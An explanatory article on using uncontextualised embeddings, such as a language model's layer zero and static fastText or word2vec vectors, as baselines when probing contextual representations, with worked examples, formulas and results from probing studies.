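# Uncontextualised embeddings as baselines for interpreting contextual representations

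## Word vectors, contextual layers and probes

An uncontextualised embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word or piece of a word and stays the same in every sentence where that word occurs. Language models start from these vectors and revise them layer by layer using the surrounding text. To find out what a model represents, researchers train small classifiers on the revised vectors and check how well they predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A classifier may predict well because the model inferred the property from the sentence, or because the word alone is enough to predict it. To distinguish these cases, researchers run the same test on uncontextualised embeddings and use that score as a baseline. The practice developed in studies of grammar between 2018 and 2021, and by 2026 it had become part of disputes over whether large language models represent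 places, dates, pain and emotion.

### From text to layer zero

A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is the word itself. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens and, if capitals don't count, four types. Each type has one uncontextualised embedding, but its tokens can have different parts of speech, since the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next.

Whole words are an awkward unit for a model because new ones, especially names, keep turning up as one collects more text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, describe the usual remedy, which is to include subwords in the vocabulary, pieces that can combine to spell words the model was not trained on. The program that cuts text into these units is a tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of building its vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring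 units that occurs most often in a training text, adds the merged pair as a new unit, and repeats the step tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies contain 50,000 to 200,000 units. Most English words end up as one unit, and rarer ones are split. For example, "lower" becomes "low" and "er" if it was missing from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin now reserve "token" for the tokenizer's output, but the probing literature mostly keeps an older, looser usage that covers both running words and pieces of them.

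The embedding table is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the model's vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the vector size used in the original transformer, the table has 25.6 million entries, all learned in training. In an example from *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the tokenizer turns "thanks for all the" into the row numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model looks up those four rows. Some models then add a second vector that encodes each token's position in the sequence. The resulting vectors are layer zero, the model's representation of its input before any layer has mixed information between positions.

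### How context gets in

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, stacks anywhere from 12 to 96 or more layers on top of this input. Within a layer, only one component takes in information from other positions, and that component is attention. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin use for teaching, attention is a weighted sum:

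$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much it contributes to position $i$. To compute the weights, the layer multiplies $x_i$ and each $x_j$ number by number and adds up the products, which gives a similarity score for each $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, and they compute several of these weighted sums in parallel. The layer then adds the result to the vector already at position $i$, so the original embedding is carried up through the layers, with each layer adding to it.

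The word "love" shows the effect. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use it as their example of a word whose part of speech depends on the sentence. Take "they love music", where it is a verb, and "their love faded", where it is a noun. At layer zero the two occurrences have the same vector: same row of the table, and same position too. Now suppose that attention in the first layer puts a weight of 0.7 on "love" itself and 0.3 on the word before it. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the weights would differ a little between the two sentences.) The sums are

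$$0.7\,x_{\text{love}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{they}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7\,x_{\text{love}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{their}}.$$

The two vectors differ by $0.3\,(x_{\text{they}} - x_{\text{their}})$. This small difference is informative because verbs often follow "they" and nouns often follow "their", and later layers can use that information. A vector that depends on the surrounding text in this way is a contextual representation.

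The condition $j \le i$ under the sum means that each position uses only itself and earlier positions. Most large language models work this way, left to right, which limits what a contextual representation can contain. In "love is blind" the first word has nothing before it, so a left-to-right model gives it the same vector, at every layer, as it would in "love thy neighbour". BERT, a 2018 transformer that many probing studies use, doesn't have this limit because it uses context from both sides of a word. ELMo, from the same year, also uses context from both sides, but it does so with two recurrent networks, which pass information along the sentence one word at a time, one forwards and one backwards. It computes its layer zero from the letters of each word instead of looking it up. All of these models still have a layer without context at the bottom and contextual layers above it.

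A second kind of uncontextualised vector comes from outside the model. Static embeddings such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText assign one vector to each word type, learned from which words occur together in a large body of text. FastText also uses the spelling of a word's parts. "Doctor" and "nurse" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so training moves their vectors close to each other. Context therefore shapes a static embedding during training, but afterwards the vector is fixed. The vector for "love", for example, blends the contexts in which the word is a noun with those in which it is a verb. Either layer zero or a static embedding can serve as the uncontextualised baseline for a contextual representation.

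### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled property from a representation. The earliest examples that Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* are two studies from 2015, which probed static embeddings to find out what word vectors contain. Other researchers soon applied the technique to the inner layers of translation systems and language models, whose contents were harder to guess.

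For part of speech the procedure runs as follows. Researchers take sentences in which people have already tagged every word, run the sentences through the language model, and store the vector that a chosen layer produces for each word. If the tokenizer has split a word, they need one vector for one label, and a common solution is to average the vectors of the pieces, as Pimentel and colleagues did with BERT. Then they fit the probe. The simplest sort, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

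$$y_i \sim \text{softmax}(A h_i + b),$$

multiplies the vector $h_i$ by a matrix $A$, adds a list of constants $b$, and converts the result into one probability per tag. With the 45 tags of their English corpus and ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, $A$ has about 46,000 entries. Other researchers use probes with one or more hidden layers, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses.

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The language model stays frozen, because otherwise it could learn the tags during the experiment, and the score would no longer reflect what it encoded beforehand. The probe's score comes from held-out sentences, which guards against a probe that has merely memorised its training sentences. This guard is limited because most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe that can identify "the" from its vector can give it the determiner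 tag it had in training. Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can do this by giving every word type a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred. Neither grammar nor context helps predict these tags, yet a linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer still got 71.2% of the held-out tags right.

Different properties call for different scores.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
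| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are right | 970 correct tags out of 1,000 give 97% |
| F1 | Balance of precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds), as $2PR/(P+R)$ | A probe labels 50 words as place names, 40 of them rightly, in a text with 80 place names: $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.5$, F1 = 0.62 |
| R-squared | For properties that are numbers, such as a latitude or a year: the share of squared error removed, compared with always predicting the average | Squared error falls from 400 to 100: R-squared = 0.75 |
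| AUC | For yes-or-no properties: how often a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance) | The sentence about pain outscores the other sentence in 90 pairs out of 100: AUC = 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy in bits | Average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label; lower is better | A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3 bits |

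Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe is. With two possible tags, a probe that always gives the right one a probability of 0.51 has the same perfect accuracy as a probe that always gives it 0.99, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits per word and the second about 0.01.

### Why a score needs a reference point

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering this requires a comparison, and researchers have tried several: always predicting the most common label, probing static embeddings, or probing a version of the model with random weights. Some also compare the score with an upper bound, such as human performance or a system built specifically for the task.

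An uncontextualised baseline can substantially change how a part-of-speech tagging result is interpreted. Most English words have one usual tag, so much of a probe's high score may be available from word identity alone, before the model uses the rest of the sentence. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) got an F1 of 96.7 from a learned mixture of ELMo's layers and 90.4 from its uncontextualised layer zero alone. They attribute the second figure to lexical priors, meaning what a word's identity reveals about its label without the surrounding words. Pimentel and colleagues found a similar pattern when measuring uncertainty about an English word's tag, which they put at 3.61 bits before anything is known about the word. FastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's to 0.23, so the static embedding had already removed 89% of the uncertainty.

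Without the baseline, raw scores can mislead about which tasks depend most on context. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reports that linear probes on several language models reached 97.2% to 97.4% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, but an F1 of only about 80 in constituency parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into its nested phrases. A linear probe on GloVe vectors scored just 18.1 on parsing, so most of the language models' parsing score depended on context, whereas most of their tagging accuracy came from the words alone.

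The natural next step is to subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trace the habit to a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman and write it as

$$\text{gap} = \text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B).$$

$X$ is the text, $\phi(X)$ the contextual representation of a token in it, $B$ the baseline vector for the same token, and Perf the score of a probe on held-out data. A separate probe is trained from scratch on each kind of vector. The two probes should be of the same type and use the same training and test items, or the gap will partly reflect the difference between the probes. If the score is cross-entropy, where lower is better, Perf is its negative, so a positive gap always favours the contextual representation. Tenney and colleagues' tagging result is then a gap of 6.3 points, and Pimentel and colleagues' is a gap of 0.16 bits.

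When the baseline score is already high, a large improvement can look minor if it is measured only in points. The 6.3-point gain in tagging eliminates about two thirds of the errors that remained at layer zero, which is why Tenney and colleagues report the relative reduction in error alongside the absolute difference.

Researchers usually take a positive gap to show that the model has drawn information about the property from the surrounding text, beyond what the word alone provides. Hewitt and colleagues interpret the gap more narrowly, as an estimate of how much more accessible the property is to the chosen kind of probe in the representation than in the baseline.

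## What layer zero contains

In the "love" example, both occurrences had the same vector at layer zero partly because each was the second word of its sentence. If one had been the fifth word, some models would have given the two different vectors before the first layer even ran. In general, layer zero is

$$h_i^{(0)} = f(t_i, i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. No other token appears in $f$, so replacing the rest of the text leaves the vector unchanged. In some models $f$ ignores the position as well, and then the vector depends only on the token's identity.

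### ELMo, BERT and Llama

ELMo's layer zero ignores position, but it is itself a small network. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, run 2,048 filters over the characters of a word, each of which responds to a short string. Two further layers process the filters' responses, and a final step compresses them to 512 numbers. In their later paper on language-model architectures, Peters and colleagues count five layers in a component of this kind. All of this computation happens within one word, so "zero" means only that no information passes between positions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that at ELMo's layer zero, the vectors of the same word in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 1.0, which means they point in the same direction.

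BERT's layer zero contains more than the word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add up three learned vectors, and the released code then normalises the sum:

$$h_i^{(0)} = \text{norm}(E_{t_i} + S_i + P_i).$$

$E_{t_i}$ is the token's row in the embedding table, $P_i$ encodes its position, and $S_i$ encodes whether it belongs to the first or the second of two texts that BERT reads together. The model normalises the vector at each position separately, rescaling its numbers to a standard mean and spread. The result doesn't depend on any other word, but the position can still help a probe, because the first word of an English sentence, for example, is much more often a pronoun or a determiner than a past-tense verb. Researchers who want only word identity therefore need $E_{t_i}$ on its own. The same is true for GPT and OPT, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language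 Modeling* (2025) lists with BERT among the models that add position vectors to their word embeddings.

Llama-type models handle position differently. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the first of these models, its developers removed the position vectors from the input and put rotary embeddings into every layer instead. These act on the queries and keys, the two transformed copies of each vector that attention compares to compute its weights. The model rotates each copy by an angle that grows with its position. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, the comparison becomes

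$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k),$$

where $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. Only the distance between the two positions affects the result. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the rotations enter attention through these products. The vectors that attention then adds up are not rotated, as the equations in *Translution* (2025) show. The vector for "love" at layer zero is therefore the same at position 2 and at position 2,000. By this strict standard ELMo and Llama have a context-free layer zero, while BERT's is free of other words but not of position.

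Layer numbering can confuse researchers who extract these vectors. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, but a widely used software library returns 33 sets of vectors, as a user shows in the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*. The set at index 0 is layer zero. In papers that number the transformer layers from 0, "layer 0" means the set at index 1, whose vectors already contain context.

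### A natural baseline, but not a neutral one

Ethayarajh includes the input layer in the analysis as a useful baseline for the layers above because it is not contextualised. It comes from the same model, with the same tokenizer and training text. In a transformer, its vectors also have as many dimensions as those of later layers, so the probes have the same number of parameters. In ELMo, the contextual vectors have twice as many dimensions because they join a forward and a backward half. The relation is closer still in Llama-type models, where the layers only add to the layer-zero vector.

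Layer zero is an unreliable record of what a word means. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, point out that training sets the embeddings and the attention weights at the same time. Training rewards good predictions by the model as a whole, regardless of whether a fact is stored in the embedding table or in a later layer. For example, the model might store the latitude of Lyon in the table, or it might store it in the part of an early layer that processes each position separately, and retrieve it from the identity of the token. In the second case, a probe would fail at layer zero and succeed at layer five even though the model had used no word except "Lyon", so the gap would be positive without any contribution from context.

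Researchers can check for this by giving the network the word alone and reading its vector at layer $\ell$. This vector has seen no other words, but it has been through the same layers as the contextual one. If $s_0$ is the probe's score at layer zero, $s_\ell$ its score at layer $\ell$ for words in sentences, and $a_\ell$ its score at layer $\ell$ for words run alone, the gap splits into two parts:

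$$s_\ell - s_0 = (a_\ell - s_0) + (s_\ell - a_\ell).$$

Suppose a probe for latitude has an R-squared of 0.30 at layer zero, 0.70 for city names run through the model alone, and 0.75 for the same names in sentences. The model's processing of the name alone accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45 gain over layer zero, and the sentence accounts for the other 0.05.

This split is only approximate. Models rarely meet one-word texts in training, so they may process them oddly, and other ways of isolating a word, such as using a fixed template or averaging over many sentences, can give different results. The word also isn't quite alone, because BERT places a marker before and after it and Llama places one in front. The vector for Llama's marker passes through every layer without taking in context. In the thread *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, a user is puzzled that the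 first vector of Llama 2's last layer is the same for every sentence. This happens because the first token is always the marker, which, like "love" in "love is blind", has nothing before it.

### What the embedding table encodes

Grindrod and Grindrod investigated whether the embedding table encodes meanings or only placeholders that later layers fill in. They used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and an improved training procedure. Its table has a row of 768 numbers for each of 50,265 tokens. They sorted these rows, without position vectors, into 200 clusters using k-means, which looks for a set number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one.

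They then read the clusters. Fifty-nine contained only symbols and word parts. In some of the others, the members shared a part of speech, a capital letter or an ending such as "-ing". In 67 clusters, the members were clearly related in meaning, for example countries, clothing, family relations, or harsh judgements such as "horrible" and "disgusting". One cluster was made up of years, another mostly of cities, and another of politicians' names, which reflects knowledge of the world as much as of language.

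Because it is easy to see a theme in a list of words, they added a statistical test based on people's ratings of thousands of English words. The ratings covered pleasantness, concreteness, how taboo a word is, the age at which people learn it, and iconicity, meaning how much its form resembles what it stands for (as in "fizzle"). For each cluster, they calculated how probable its ratings would be if its words were drawn at random from the vocabulary, and compared the result with 100,000 actual random draws. In the cluster containing "horrible", 79% of the 340 words with a pleasantness rating scored below 4 on the nine-point scale, compared with 18% of all rated words.

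| Rating | Clusters with a distribution too unusual for chance, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

73 clusters passed on at least one rating. The threshold was a probability of 0.00005, so chance would produce about 0.05 false positives across all 1,000 tests. But the clusters may not follow the rated properties themselves. For example, a cluster of medical terms passed the taboo test, probably because it contains words like "cancer". Two of the six taboo clusters had only one rated word each. Grindrod and Grindrod also suspect that the iconicity result comes from something simpler, such as the number of syllables.

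Even so, the embeddings clearly carry information about how words are related, and this affects how to read a layer-zero score. A probe can memorise the labels of words in its training set, as it did with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, but for words it has not seen, it depends on related words having similar vectors. The clusters show that many do, including years and countries, so a probe at layer zero may well place an unfamiliar country name among the countries. Clustering does not measure how precisely the probe could date an event or locate a town.

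### Names in several pieces

Many names that researchers want to probe have no row in the embedding table. Suppose a tokenizer splits the invented town name "Velmarburg" into "Vel", "mar" and "burg", whose layer-zero vectors are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, 0). Averaging these vectors is one of at least three ways to get a single vector for a probe that predicts the town's latitude.

| Baseline | Vector for "Velmarburg" | Which names share the vector |
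|---|---|---|
| Last piece | (5, 0) | Every name whose last piece is "burg" |
| Mean of the pieces | (2, 1) | Names with the same pieces in another order, such as "Velburgmar" |
| Whole-word vector from a static embedding | (3, 4), say | Normally none |

The last piece carries some information. One of the RoBERTa clusters that Grindrod and Grindrod set aside consists of endings of place names, such as "ville" and "ford". A probe could learn from "burg" that the name probably belongs to a town, perhaps a German-speaking one, but it would have to predict the same latitude for Velmarburg as for every other name with that last piece. The mean of the pieces also includes the evidence from "Vel" and "mar". A whole-word vector can reflect how the training text described the town, if the town appeared there often enough. It is therefore often the hardest of the three to beat, and a gap measured against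 the last piece is little evidence of whether the model would beat the whole-word vector.

By later layers, attention has brought information from the earlier pieces into the last piece's vector. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work in which researchers had a model describe in words its own vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layer 4, and Diana only at layer 6. Much of the difference between the vectors at layer zero and layer 6 would therefore come from combining the parts of the name, which the model can do without the rest of the sentence.

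Researchers can separate this effect from the effect of the surrounding sentence by running the whole name through the network on its own. They also need to combine the pieces the same way at the layers they compare. If they average the pieces at layer zero but take the last piece at layer 10, the gap between the layers will partly reflect the change of method.

### Probes that read the last token

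When a property belongs to a whole text, such as whether it describes someone in pain, researchers often probe the vector of the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that position has access to the whole text. At layer zero, though, this vector represents only the last token.

If 200 sentences, half of them about pain, all end in a full stop, the layer-zero vectors for that final token are identical in a Llama-type model. A probe on those vectors must give the same answer every time, so it gets 50% right. This is usual with chat models, because the software adds the same marker to the end of every prompt. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors, the vectors for the full stops would differ with sentence length, and a probe could beat chance if the sentences about pain were longer. If the sentences about pain are instead all questions and the others all statements, the last token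 is a question mark in one class and a full stop in the other, and a probe at layer zero gets 100% right.

If the probe gets 95% at layer 20 in both cases, the gap is 45 points in the first and minus 5 in the second. The difference comes entirely from the punctuation. Neither baseline shows whether layer 20 represents pain or just the presence of a word like "hurts" in the sentence.

A more informative baseline is the average of all the tokens' layer-zero vectors, which reflects word choice but not word order. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies it to Gemma 2, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model. For each emotion, the study averaged the input embeddings of the tokens in a set of stories, starting from the 50th token. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 before any layer had run. Much of the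 contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions was also present. Only one of the measured signals was weak in the embeddings and strong in the middle of the network, with a correlation of 0.179 at layer zero and 0.668 at layer 31. If the stories had ended in the same token, a last-token baseline would have missed all of the similarity in these averages.

### Look-ups at later layers

In the models described so far, a word's identity enters only at the input. Some recent models also add vectors for the word at later layers. Google's Gemma 3n, designed for phones and laptops, has per-layer embeddings, which the *Gemma 3n model overview* describes as data added "as each layer runs". The smallest Gemma 4 models use them too. In the E2B version, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the ordinary embedding table has 400 million parameters and the per-layer embeddings have 2,340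 million, more than the 1,870 million in the transformer layers.

Sebastian Raschka explains the procedure step by step. The model uses the token's number to look up a vector for every layer, and adds to it a transformed copy of the ordinary embedding. Each layer first runs its attention and its other components as usual and then brings in its own vector. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give equations for this last step, which amount to

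$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{norm}\big(U_\ell\,(g_\ell \odot p_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the usual computation, $p_\ell$ is the token's vector for this layer, and $U_\ell$ is a learned matrix. The layer computes the gate $g_\ell$ from $h'_\ell$ and multiplies it with $p_\ell$ entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each entry of $p_\ell$ gets through.

In these models, a gap can arise because a later layer has looked up information that was not in the token's layer-zero vector. Layer zero still identifies the token, since each token has its own row, but a probe given only this row cannot read the contents of another table. Lyon's latitude raises the same problem, but here the extra information is in a table that researchers can inspect, so they can add the per-layer vectors to the baseline and see how much of the gap remains. EmbeddingGemma 2 does not need this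 addition, because Schechter Vera and colleagues removed the separate table and compute every $p_\ell$ from the input embeddings. They found that this improved both the model's performance and its efficiency.

Engram, a component developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up short phrases instead of single tokens. Cheng and colleagues insert it at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables. A gate then compares the retrieved vectors with the model's current vector and lets little through if they don't match. The retrieved vectors contain context by the definition of layer zero, because at the word "Wales" the model retrieves different vectors after "Princess of" and after "coast of". Cheng and colleagues nevertheless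 call them context-independent because the tables are fixed.

Released models already work this way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters and another 552 billion in the main network, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies similar look-ups for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that Qwen keeps a step from the original Engram that also blends in retrieved vectors from up to nine positions earlier, while DeepSeek dropped it. Some older designs add phrase vectors to the input itself, so the vectors that enter the first layer already depend on the preceding words. Researchers who want an uncontextualised baseline for such a model have to use the token's own row in the embedding table.

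The look-ups matter most for probes of factual knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in a trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that some of the loss may have occurred because the model never ran without Engram in training. In such a model, a probe for a town's latitude could improve abruptly at layer 2 because a table supplied information about the name. Comparing the probe's scores just before and just after the look-up would show how much of its gain over the layer-zero baseline came from the table.

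## FastText and other static vectors as an outside reference

A probe at layer zero misses information, such as the latitude of Lyon, that the model stores in later layers or separate look-up tables. A static embedding comes from a different and much simpler system with no later layers, so everything that system has learned about a word must be in the word's vector. Pimentel and colleagues used fastText this way, comparing it with BERT in eleven languages.

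### How fastText builds a vector

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, built fastText on skip-gram, a version of word2vec that learns vectors by predicting each word's neighbours. For a training text $w_1, \dots, w_T$, skip-gram aims to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{c \in C_t} \log p(w_c \mid w_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the set of positions close to $t$. In "the nurse entered the hospital", for example, the neighbours of "nurse" within three positions include "entered" and "hospital".

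In practice, skip-gram turns the prediction into a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a given word occurs near "nurse". The real neighbours are the positive cases. The negative cases are words drawn at random from the vocabulary, five for each neighbour in Bojanowski and colleagues' experiments, which is why the method is called negative sampling. If $s(w,c)$ is a score for how well the word $w$ goes with the neighbour $c$, and $N$ is the set of random words, the loss for one neighbour is

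$$\log\left(1 + e^{-s(w,c)}\right) + \sum_{n \in N} \log\left(1 + e^{s(w,n)}\right).$$

The loss falls when the real neighbour's score goes up and the random words' scores go down. In word2vec the score is $u_w \cdot v_c$, the dot product of a vector for $w$ as the central word and a vector for $c$ as a neighbour. Researchers usually keep the $u$ vectors as the embeddings.

FastText changes only the score. It gives a vector $z_g$ to every character n-gram, a string of $n$ consecutive characters, and adds up the scores of the n-grams in the word:

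$$s(w,c) = \sum_{g \in G_w} z_g \cdot v_c.$$

This is the same as giving the word the vector $u_w = \sum_{g \in G_w} z_g$. To find the set $G_w$, the program marks the beginning and end of the word with angle brackets and takes every string of three to six characters, along with the whole word. "Where" gives 15 units:

| Length | Units in "where" |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere`, `re>` |
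| 4 | `<whe`, `wher`, `here`, `ere>` |
| 5 | `<wher`, `where`, `here>` |
| 6 | `<where`, `where>` |
| Whole word | `<where>` |

The brackets keep the string `her` inside "where" separate from the word "her", which is `<her>`. They also give word endings their own vectors. "Kindness" and "politeness" both contain `ness>`, so training on either word adjusts the vector for `ness>`, which comes to reflect the neighbouring words such nouns share. To see which n-grams mattered most, Bojanowski and colleagues left them out one at a time and measured how much the word's vector changed. The top three for "politeness" were `polite`, `ness>` and `eness>`, and for the French verb form "finissions" they included the ending `ions>`.

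The n-grams are most useful for grammar in languages with many word endings. On analogy questions about grammatical forms, fastText raised skip-gram's accuracy from 52.8% to 77.8% in Czech, but only from 70.1% to 74.9% in English. It did not improve accuracy on questions about meaning, and in German it lowered accuracy on those questions from 66.5% to 62.3%.

FastText has no whole-word vector for a word that was missing from its training text, but it can still add up the vectors of the word's character n-grams. For the invented town of Velmarburg, these include `burg>`, which suggests a German town, but the vector contains no information specific to Velmarburg. Because the software returns a vector whether or not it saw the word in training, a fastText baseline for rare names can become a test of spelling without the researcher noticing.

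### Which static vectors?

Word2vec and GloVe don't use spelling and have no vectors for unseen words. Word2vec learns from one stretch of text at a time, either with skip-gram or with CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours. GloVe instead uses counts of how often words occur together in the whole corpus, as *Better Word Embeddings by Disentangling Contextual n-Gram Information* (2019) explains. Either is a better choice than fastText for finding out what co-occurrence can supply without help from word endings. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports results with both fastText and word2vec for this reason, since one could object that fastText's vectors absorb word structure and don't represent "pure" lexical meaning. (The study also gives the counterargument, that word structure contributes to meaning.)

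"FastText" refers to more than one set of vectors. The older set, *Wiki word vectors*, comes from skip-gram trained on Wikipedia. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the newer set, which uses CBOW with a learned weight for each neighbouring position, adds web text, and keeps only n-grams of five characters, so `ness>` is still a unit but `ed>` is not. Across ten languages, average accuracy on analogies rose from 51.0% with the default skip-gram model to 66.7% with all the changes, and in Finnish from 35.9% to 70.3%. The same language model could therefore show a larger gain over the older vectors than over the newer ones.

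### What each baseline can show

FastText differs from layer zero in several ways that affect the gap in probe performance, including its training text and objective. Grave and colleagues trained the newer FastText vectors on Wikipedia and web pages from 2017, so those vectors contain nothing about Covid. The word appears many times in a recent language model's training text, and if a probe does better on the model's vectors, the reason may be the newer text. FastText also learns only from words a few positions apart, while a language model's embedding table learns whatever helps the layers above it make predictions.

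The vectors also differ in size. FastText's have 300 numbers and those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 4,096, so a linear probe on Llama's vectors has almost 14 times as many weights to fit. Finally, fastText gives a word one vector even if the model's tokenizer splits it into several tokens. For names of several words, such as "New York", researchers still need to average the word vectors, unless they use vectors trained for whole Wikipedia entities.

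Two simpler baselines contain only the word's identity. A one-hot vector has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. A random vector, drawn once for each word and then kept fixed, also identifies the word but uses fewer dimensions. The baselines differ most in how they let a probe handle a word missing from its labelled training examples.

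| Baseline | What the vector holds | What a probe can use for a new word |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Word identity | Only the overall frequency of the labels |
| Random, fixed per word | Word identity, in fewer dimensions | Only the overall frequency of the labels |
| Word2vec or GloVe | Identity and typical neighbours in an outside corpus | Labels of words with similar neighbours |
| FastText | The same, plus spelling | Labels of words with similar neighbours or endings |
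| Layer zero | Identity of the model's tokens, whatever training stored in the embedding table, and in some models position | Labels of related tokens, as far as the table places them close together |

A probe's gain over layer zero measures what the model's own layers add to their input, while its gain over fastText measures what the model offers beyond word co-occurrence and spelling. Suppose a probe for whether a word names a food gets 70% at layer zero, 90% at layer 10 and 90% with fastText. The layers have made the property easier to read, but co-occurrence and spelling alone make it just as easy. The 90% is therefore no evidence of anything more sophisticated, though it doesn't show that the model arrives at the property in the same way as fastText.

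### Static vectors against BERT

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) compared the newer fastText vectors with the final layer of multilingual BERT, a single model trained on 104 languages. They probed for grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They wanted to know how many of a vector's dimensions a probe needs, as well as how well it scores. With an ordinary neural probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions one by one would require training about 38,400 probes for a single property.

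Their solution was a probe that has to be trained only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, it fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to the vectors of the words with that value. It then compares how well the Gaussians explain a new vector:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\, \mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\, \mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}.$$

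Here $h_C$ is the vector restricted to a set of dimensions $C$, and $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ are the mean and covariance for those dimensions. To test a different set, the researchers only needed to select the matching entries of the full mean and covariance. They added dimensions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved predictions on held-out words.

FastText's two best dimensions removed on average 31% of the uncertainty about a property, about twice as much as BERT's. At 50 dimensions, fastText led by only 5 percentage points. FastText needed roughly 10 dimensions to encode a property and BERT roughly 35. But BERT was ahead in the Indic languages at two dimensions, and on animacy, gender and number at 50.

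The result shows that grammatical information is more concentrated in fastText than in BERT, which makes fastText a hard baseline to beat with a small probe. The result is weaker evidence about how much information each representation contains in total. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that real embeddings are unlikely to follow a Gaussian, and where they don't, the probe underestimates what they contain. Using the final layer of a multilingual model may also put BERT at a disadvantage.

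Probing results for properties of whole sentences depend heavily on how researchers combine the word vectors. Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2020), in *Contextual and Non-Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained linear probes to predict 68 features of 23,943 English sentences, such as sentence length and the depth of the parse tree. They combined the vectors of each sentence by taking the mean, sum, maximum or minimum in each dimension. Averaged over all four methods and all of BERT's layers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.53 for BERT and 0.56 for word2vec. Predictions based only on sentence length reached 0.38.

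Word2vec's lead comes from averaging the results over different methods of combining word vectors. With the mean, BERT was ahead at every layer except the last, by up to 0.066, but with the sum it was behind at every layer. With each model's best method, BERT reached about 0.64 at its fifth layer and word2vec reached 0.60. The difference is small because the combined word2vec vectors contain information from every word in the sentence. When Miaschi and Dell'Orletta gave the probe the vector of only one word per sentence, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.24 for word2vec and 0.53 to 0.64 for the same layer of BERT. A single BERT vector therefore contained a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence, which the comparison of combined vectors had mostly hidden.

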